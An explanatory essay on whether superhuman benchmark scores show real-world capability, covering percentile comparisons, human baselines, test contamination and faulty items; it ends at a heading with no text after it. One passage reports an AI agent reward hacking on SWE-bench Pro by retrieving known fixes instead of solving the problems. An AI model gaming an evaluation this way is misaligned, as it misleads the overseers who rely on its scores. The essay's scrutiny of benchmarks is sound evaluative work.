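# Whether Superhuman Test Scores Show Superhuman Capability in the World

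## The claim, the objection and the steps from a score to power

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models with each other or with people. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. Two well-known mathematics benchmarks are GSM-8K, which has over eight thousand word problems at elementary-school level, and FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes both and adds that companies and the media rely on benchmark results whenever they announce that AI has surpassed humans.

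Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test, with 2,500 questions on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present the test, to which nearly a thousand experts contributed, in a Nature article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The makers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if any model got it right, as Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter explain in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). Low early scores were therefore no surprise. OpenAI's strongest model at the time, o1, got 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

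"Working with tools" matters because a model's score depends on its set-up. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported 25.4% on the same exam for the model alone and 38.6% with aids such as web search. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, a version that put several agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser) on each problem reached 44.4%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of benchmarks for humanlike general intelligence. The model scored 62.7% with the testers' own harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

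Which of those two numbers to use depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use.

### What "superhuman" can mean

"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, better than experts, or better than everyone alive, and these are very different achievements. Humanity's Last Exam includes a question on closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. On that question, a model that knows even a little Hebrew is ahead of the average adult but still far behind a Hebraist.

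Researchers who try to define the word use different comparison groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank systems by percentile among adults who already have the skill in question, so a test of English writing counts only people who are fluent and literate in English. Their "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile and their "Expert" level at the 90th. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a specialised subject, the same model will usually look better by the Burnell measure than by the Morris one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single well-educated adult as the comparison.

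A system can be superhuman in one domain and useless outside it, as AlphaGo is with the board game Go. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Here, a "superhuman score" means a score above that of a stated group of people, since the phrase has no definite meaning without one.

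### The claim and the objection

The claim is that the best models already outperform large parts of the population, including many experts, on tests. Some proponents go well beyond tests. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that at the start of the year AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientist, and "now it's mostly smarter than them". The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports no test to support this comparison. A month later, in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and help discover new science.

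Like people who sell AI, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, cites such results, but as a warning. One of its examples is that OpenAI's model o3 beats 99.9% of human coders in the programming contest Codeforces. This claim is easier to check than Altman's because it names a test and a comparison group.

Musk made both the claim and the objection at Grok 4's launch. He said the model was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions" on academic questions, but that "it has not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", though he said it was only a matter of time before it did, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025).

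The objection is that passing tests does not confer the ability to make new weapons or discoveries, because exam questions have answers that somebody already knows. Riemer and Peter use the example of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they practise. We can reasonably expect a student who does well on it to become a competent lawyer. When a language model does well, they argue, we learn only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not whether it can counsel a nervous client. Humanity's Last Exam concedes part of this in a passage that Riemer and Peter quote, which says that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

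In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes the case from his own experience. He was a straight-A student who could guess what examiners would ask, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He concludes that current benchmarks reward exactly what he was good at, and that breakthroughs come from people who ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask.

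The argument about weapons is similar. Models have outscored expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problems. The objector replies that answering questions is different from growing a virus, and that making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

The objection is logically correct but weaker than it sounds. A thermometer reading does not cause a fever, but it is good evidence of one, and the useful question about a test score is likewise what it is evidence for. Riemer and Peter answer that for AI a test measures "only performance on the test itself". This is a factual claim about how scores relate to everything else a model does, so it needs to be checked by observation, but they support it mainly with an argument about the nature of language models.

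People who expect great discoveries from reasoning alone point out that Einstein arrived at relativity without a laboratory of his own, while Wolf cites him as someone who rejected what every good student had learned.

### Six questions between a score and power

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that people rarely get from a benchmark result to a consequential claim in one step. They generalise the score to further questions, read it as a sign of some capability, expect that capability to show up in a product, and then make decisions on that basis. Six questions make it possible to check the steps from a score to power one part at a time. A model that does well on the bar exam can serve as the example for most of them.

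1. Which people did the model outscore? They might be everyone who sat the exam, those who passed, or practising lawyers.
2. Does the score reflect the ability in the test's name? The model may have met the questions, or close relatives of them, in its training data. Mitchell's post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, written in 2024 against a headline in Nature, warns that beating people on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title is not the same as beating them at reading comprehension.
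3. Does that ability carry over to other tasks? An exam supplies the facts of the case. A research request from a client may leave half of them out, and the model has to find the current law for itself.
4. Does it hold in real work? Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. Magesh and colleagues, whose 2025 evaluation Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of the leading products.
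5. Does it extend to discoveries or weapons? A law exam has little bearing here. With an exam in physics or virology, this is the point at which Wolf's objection applies.
6. Does it give power? A superb lawyer does not run the country. Skill turns into power only with money, access, legal authority or the cooperation of other people.

The order matters because each question covers something the previous one leaves open. If the answer to one is no, the argument stops there, but the earlier conclusions still hold. For example, a model can be better than most lawyers at legal reasoning and still be a poor choice for a particular firm.

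It is easy to miss one of these questions, usually because the same noun describes both the test and the work. A benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", so the score seems to transfer. As a check, Reynolds proposes recording five things for each piece of evidence: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For the benchmark, these might be a particular build of a model, questions written to a template, a fixed prompt, a correct answer and the date of the test. For the firm, they would be a model plus a legal database plus a lawyer who reviews the draft; the requests that clients send; the firm's own procedures; a serious defect left in the final memo; and the next six months. None of the five entries matches, and each mismatch needs its own evidence.

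### How confidence shrinks along the chain

Suppose the first question is settled, since it concerns who took the test, and a careful reader is 80% confident of a "yes" at each of the five steps that remain. If the steps are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The running total goes 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33. Someone who finds every single step likely should, on these numbers, find the conclusion unlikely.

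The 0.8 here is a degree of belief, and a test score cannot replace it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a score of 82% on an agent benchmark does not mean the agent has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has properly established how well the grading tracks that capability in the benchmarks the paper examines.

The steps are not independent, however, and this affects the answer considerably. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the model has a broad ability, in which case each step holds with probability 0.95, and a 25% chance that it is mainly good at exams, in which case each step holds with probability 0.35. Each step alone still has a probability of 0.8 (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the probability that all five hold is now about 0.58, because success at one step makes the others more likely. Learning that one step holds raises the probability of the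 next from 0.80 to about 0.88.

Dependence can also work in the other direction, so that a better result at one step makes the next one worse. Reynolds gives the example of high-scoring systems whose mistakes are more fluent, which makes human reviewers more likely to trust them. In the extreme case, the five possible failures never coincide. If each has a 20% chance, one of them is certain to happen, and the chance that the whole chain holds is zero. At the other extreme, the steps all succeed or fail together, and the chance is 0.8. So if we know only that each step has a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance for the whole chain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The upper limit expresses in numbers a remark Reynolds quotes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link.

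The evidence for the steps can overlap too. If two studies use the same leaked questions or test closely related models, an error in the first probably recurs in the second. Two reassuring results from such studies should therefore raise confidence less than two independent results would.

A worse problem is that the multiplication may leave out a step. In a hypothetical case from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly on a benchmark, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Multiplying the two gives a reassuring 89%. But if the tool also misses a controlling precedent on one request in five, and the draft does not reveal the omission, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both original figures are still true. The toy calculation shows why a long argument needs more support than a short one, but it would be nearly worthless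 for estimating the risk from a real model.

### When direct evidence makes the chain unnecessary

Nobody has to start from the score. A law firm, for example, can run a sample of its own requests through the tool and the reviewing lawyer, then count the defects in the resulting memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because evidence from the actual work makes the earlier steps unnecessary. The firm can make its decision before the argument about "general legal reasoning" is settled. Burnell and colleagues, who want a large new battery of cognitive tests, agree that such tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work.

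Discoveries are the clearest case. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, suggested that a truly original scientific prediction would be better evidence than standardised tests, which developers can game, or AI art, whose merit is a matter of taste. If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the proof survives checking, it supports the claim that AI can contribute to major discoveries in mathematics, even if the model had seen some exam's questions in training.

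The shortcut supports only the claim it reaches. A proof does not show that exam scores predict proofs, and it is little evidence of capability in chemistry, where someone has to run the reaction. Three claims are therefore worth keeping separate, although the word "superhuman" is often used for all of them.

The claim about work is that a model can do the jobs people now do for a living, to a standard that the customer would accept. Altman made a more modest claim in Abu Dhabi, that AI can do many parts of white-collar jobs. The claim about discovery is that a model can find out things that no one knew. Judging this claim depends heavily on what counts as a discovery. Wolf expected AI to produce outstandingly elegant proofs before long, but said in advance that he would not count them as breakthroughs of Einstein's kind, which he thinks must open a new field of questions. The claim about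 weapons is that a model enables someone to build a weapon that they could not have built with only a library and the internet. Whether any of these capabilities would bring power is a further question.

Direct evidence is easy to get for work and has lately become plentiful for discovery in mathematics. For weapons, the most direct evidence would be an attack, and no government can wait for that, so judgements about weapons have to rely on the intermediate steps far more than judgements about work or discovery do.

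## Establish which people the model has outscored

A percentile is the share of a group that scored below a given result. A candidate who scores higher than 620 out of 1,000 candidates is at the 62nd percentile. The score depends only on the candidate's answers, but the percentile also depends on who else sat the test, so the same answers would earn a higher percentile in a weaker group.

Without a full list of scores, statisticians often assume that the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). They then need only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. A score x lies

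z = (x − μ) / σ

standard deviations above the mean, and a standard table gives the share of the curve below z. That share is 50% for z = 0, about 84% for z = 1 and about 98% for z = 2.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points are for multiple-choice questions and half are for essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, above the usual pass mark of 270.

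Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to trace the source of OpenAI's top-10% figure for GPT-4. OpenAI cited no source, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The best lead was a footnote by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois charts were available online, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

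But many people who fail in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters, and repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are also retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated the percentile among first-timers. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

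To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270. On the same curve that is about 31% of first-timers, and GPT-4's percentile among the rest is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

Martínez's abstract gives 48% here, but his detailed results have 45%, and they assign the 48th percentile to a score of 300. His estimates for the whole exam and its two halves are:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and written tasks |
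| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The same answers therefore rank in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, depending on which test-takers they are compared with. On the written half, which is closer to lawyers' daily work, GPT-4 scored lower than most people who passed.

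GPT-4's essay score may also be too high. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly (75.6% correct against the original 75.7%). But he found that the essay graders reported no official marking guide and no training in bar exam grading, and that they did not grade blind at first. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th on the essays among first-time test takers.

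Percentiles are this sensitive because many candidates score near the middle, where a few extra points move a test-taker past many others. Changing the prompt has a similar effect. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when it was also given worked examples and tailored instructions. Among those who passed, these scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

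The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute is over GPT-4's ranking and has little bearing on whether it passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual passing mark.

In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends comparing the model with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the comparison is meant to be with actual lawyers. Even those who passed had just spent months studying for the exam. An experienced lawyer who took it without preparation might well score lower than they did and still be a much better lawyer.

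### What an IQ means for a model

An IQ score, like a percentile, shows how a person ranks against other people. Test makers give an IQ test to a large sample of people, the norm group, chosen to resemble the general population. They convert the raw scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean, or about the 84th percentile, and 130 is about the 98th.

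Test makers convert raw scores to IQs separately for each age group, because a ten-year-old and a forty-year-old with the same IQ answer different numbers of questions correctly. A model has no age, so whoever converts its raw score has to pick an age group, and the resulting IQ depends partly on that choice.

The norms also assume that everyone took the test with the same instructions and time limit, and without having seen the puzzles before. A model may have seen the puzzles in training, or may be given a written description of a picture puzzle instead of the picture. Its score also depends on its set-up. Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 so much that a similar change on an IQ test would give one model two very different IQs.

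Very high IQ scores are unreliable even for people. Only about one person in 740 should score above 145, so a norm group of 2,000 would include only two or three. Anyone who says a model has an IQ of 160 is comparing it with people who are probably not in the sample.

Suppose a model scored 130 on a fair IQ test. A person's score is informative because people who are good at the test's puzzles tend to be good at many other mental tasks. Psychologists learned this by testing people, and it could be false of models. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) therefore advises researchers to check whether a model's success extends beyond a single test, and to specify which human population they are comparing it with. Psychologists' usual participants are disproportionately Western, educated and rich, and so are the people who wrote much of the training data. Without evidence from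 other tests, an IQ of 130 means only that the model solved as many puzzles as someone at the 98th percentile of the norm group.

### Choosing the people and the conditions

Unlike the bar exam, most benchmarks aren't routinely taken by people, so their makers have to recruit people to produce a human baseline. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has two baselines. Experts in the relevant field score about 65%, and non-experts with web access about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). A model that scored 50% would be superhuman compared with the non-experts but well below the experts.

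In practice, "the best human" means the best of the people who took the test, so the top score depends partly on how many took it. If scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, we should expect the top scorer among ten people to get about 73, and the top scorer among a thousand to get about 99. Small samples also make averages less reliable. With the same spread, the average of five people has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, compared with 3 points for a hundred people. A model that beats a five-person average by ten points may not have beaten the average of the wider group.

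A team can score much higher than any of its members, particularly on a test that covers several subjects. If five specialists each get 90% in their own subject and 20% in the other four, each of them scores 34% on the whole test. If they pass each question to the right specialist, they score 90% as a team.

The conditions under which people took a test matter as much as who they were. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

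Kang and colleagues then tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, each question cut down to two possible answers. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image got 81.0%. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. This contrast is extreme, since nobody would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as the ordinary baseline. But even with unlimited viewing, people who read the question only after the image had gone scored about five points lower than those who read it first. Few benchmark papers mention such a detail.

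One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in the new study scored at most 60.6% on questions where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is rough because the study used a sample of the questions and a different answer format. Still, the participants could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to make out on their screens. A model that outscores people under those conditions may simply have had a sharper image.

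Pay and motivation are harder to see in a published score, but they matter because bored participants guess. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks into their online study, and 84 of the 100 participants passed all of them. The number of attempts also has to match between people and models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% on single attempts, but only 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to be right on every repeat and every closely related variant. A human baseline from one sitting should be compared with the single-attempt scores. An employer who needs the same task done correctly every day should care more about the stricter scores, and would need to test people repeatedly as well.

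Readers can check a human baseline against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences from the model's test. If they have no human baseline, they explain why. When a press release calls a model superhuman but leaves out all of this information, readers can't check the claim.

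### An exam that no one person could pass

Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and its questions typically require graduate-level training or very specialised knowledge. The main results table in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* has scores for eight models and none for people. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for writing good questions that models failed, not for taking the exam.

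*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on a method for scientific reasoning, puts the average score for human experts above 90%. The main text of the *Nature* article contains no such result. The figure is plausible only if each expert answers questions from their own field, since no individual could come close to it on the whole test.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam's questions, so a perfect mathematician who knew nothing else would score about 41%, plus a few lucky guesses. Someone who also answered every physics question (9%) and every computer science question (10%) correctly would score about 60%. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is very likely more than any living person could score without AI, even with a search engine and a generous time limit.

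The score is therefore superhuman in the sense of being better than any individual's. The model could still score lower than the right specialist in every one of the hundred subjects, since its 74.2% is below the 90% that a full set of specialists might reach. The total does not show whether the model beats specialists in their own subjects. Testing that would require giving each subject's questions to several specialists who had not written them, and comparing their scores with the model's subject by subject.

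Scores rose from 8% to 74.2% in less than two years. Part of the rise comes from tools, but most of it would remain without them. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, got 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code, according to a copy of the company's results that hugobowne posted in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond instead, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. HLE-Diamond is a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, which models answer without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the company's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. That score is not comparable with Fable's 74.2%, because the model, the questions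 and the tools all differ.

### When the answer key sets the limit

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions whose answers someone already knew. David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this limits what such tests can reveal. When the best people and a model both get full marks, the test cannot show whether the model is slightly or vastly better than they are.

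When the experts who wrote the answer key are sometimes wrong, a better model can score lower than a worse one. Imagine 1,000 medical scans labelled by radiologists who overlooked an early cancer in 50 of them. A model that repeats the radiologists' judgement every time scores 100%, while one that also spots the 50 missed cancers scores 95%. Manheim notes that the errors could be discovered a year later, when those patients develop cancers that doctors can see, but only if somebody goes back to check.

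His main example is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and the grades would have tracked its real strength for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have broken down, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess avoided the problem because programs can play each other. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

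1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 200-point lead corresponds to 0.76 and a 400-point lead to 0.91. No human has to understand the moves, so the scale continues past the best human player, whereas a percentile among people stops at 100.

The rules of chess determine who wins, but most work has no rule that determines which result is better. Artificial Analysis does use Elo ratings for one of its tests of office work, based on comparisons between pairs of results. If the judge can't recognise the better result, these ratings measure the judge's preferences rather than the quality of the work.

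Manheim's argument applies less in some cases. He expects superhuman mathematics to be noticeable, because people can check a proof that they could not have found. A test with a known answer key can also reveal superhuman speed, if a model does in a minute what takes an expert a day. Nearly a thousand specialists built Humanity's Last Exam, so its ceiling is far above what any individual could score. The exam can show that a model knows more than any one of them, but not more than all of them together.

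The hardest cases are those where people must accept a model's advice before anyone can see whether it was good. Manheim imagines a system that prescribes a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient but that would work better than their own choice. The doctors would mark the answer as an error and withhold the drug, so no one would see that the system was right.

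## Check that the score reflects the ability named

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Contamination, faulty questions, shortcuts, selective reporting and chance commonly undermine construct validity in AI benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of whether models can fix software, has had most of these problems.

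Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from problems that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a written description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewing each, and kept the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. It abandoned that set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

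### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A model trained on an answer can repeat it, so its score partly measures memory. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its projects, problem descriptions and fixes are all public.

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems.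 Gemini could reproduce both, including the line numbers, from a problem's ID number alone. OpenAI's account shows that the models had seen some of the problems before, but we can't tell from it how much this raised their scores because it doesn't give the number of problems affected.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) puts a number on it for four other models. These are base models, which have been through the first stage of training on bulk text but not the later tuning. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out the following questions of the test in order, with the correct answers. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and even kept a typing error from one of the originals. The researchers then recalculated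 each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Recited questions marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, while two of the models barely change. The corrected score can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The correction counts only word-for-word copies, so the score can also be too high.

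Reworded copies of test questions matter too. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. For 76% of a set of Codeforces problems, and for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP, they found at least one training example that poses the same task in other words or supplies the key idea. Developers' filters for removing test questions look for matching strings of text, and the best of them caught only 6.5% of these duplicates.

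To measure the effect, the team trained models on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They mixed these questions with other data at about the rate they had found in real training data (4 items in 10,000). Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. In the team's wider experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the evidence of this is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison test both before and after the training.

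The clearest warning sign that a model has seen test material is that it knows something it could not have worked out. A task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Other signs are harder to interpret. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines the common method of giving a model the first part of a question to see whether it can complete the rest, and finds errors in both directions, because models can complete some text they never saw and later training can hide what they did see.

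Comparing scores on old questions with scores on questions written after training ended is a better check for memorisation, if the two sets are otherwise alike. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of understanding online discussions, found that models did not score systematically higher on threads from 2008 to 2018 than on threads from early 2026. But the old threads came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so some memorisation could have been hidden if the old threads were harder.

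### Faulty questions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was tests that required details the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for a problem from the code-checking tool Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that doesn't use that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. The tests for one problem from the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

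These faults make scores too low. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 80.9%. The limit is approximate because a model can sometimes guess the missing name. Still, a score well above it would be suspicious, since the easiest way to produce an unmentioned name is to have seen it before.

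The figure of 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of three of the projects review failed solutions to 27 of the benchmark's problems. In only one of these problems had the tests rejected a valid solution. The two results are probably compatible. Weaker models fail mostly through their own mistakes, and as models improve those mistakes disappear, so broken problems cause a growing share of the failures that remain.

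Other tests are too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a language model to write stricter tests for 251 of the 500 problems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions by AI agents, and the five leading agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* points out that even a good test of this kind checks only whether the code works, not whether it is well written.

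OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of its problems. Many of the tests barely checked the feature in question, and one set required a wrong answer because the benchmark's makers had copied it from a version of the project that still contained the bug. OpenAI later ran its own audit. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In one case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two.

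The best models had nonetheless passed 80.3% of the public problems. If 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, guesswork or prior knowledge.

Wrong answer keys are a particular danger in exams at the edge of human knowledge, where few people can check them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 as released, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The repairs raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. Many of the 1,832 questions not accepted as released must still have had usable answers, unless models had memorised the mistakes, because Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is equivalent to matching the key on about 1,850 questions.

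Faulty grading can distort a score even when the questions are sound. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a check of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, an elementary-school mathematics test, as run in one widely used test suite. About 30 were invalid, roughly 28 because of grading problems and only one or two because of a wrong answer or ambiguous wording.

A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones may be faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searches for faulty questions with a statistical model of how each question relates to a test-taker's ability. Of the 200 most suspect questions across seven benchmarks, 95% were faulty. Faulty questions can also help detect contamination, because a model that repeatedly agrees with the answer key where the key is wrong has probably learned the key.

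### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well by using a pattern that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Melanie Mitchell gives two examples in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. One system accurately classified photographs of skin tumours as malignant or harmless, partly by detecting rulers, which were less likely to appear in photographs of harmless tumours. Another did well on a test of natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, because certain keywords happened to go with certain answers. Neither system had seen the test questions in training. Because the patterns were in the questions, testing the first system on new photographs from the same clinics would not have exposed the problem, though cropping out the rulers would have.

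Agents can also cheat more directly by looking up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an investigation at Cursor, a company that sells coding software. On SWE-bench Pro, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history. With both routes blocked, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

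The model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all the problems, but blocking the lookups lowered its score by only 14 points. It could evidently solve most of those problems by itself and copied the fixes because they were available. Cheating on a problem therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't have solved it.

Finding an existing fix is a reasonable thing for a programmer to do. It spoils the score only because people use the score to predict how a model will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes later project history when it runs the older benchmark, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. Readers of a developer's own results should look for a statement that the developer took similar precautions.

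### Selective reporting and chance

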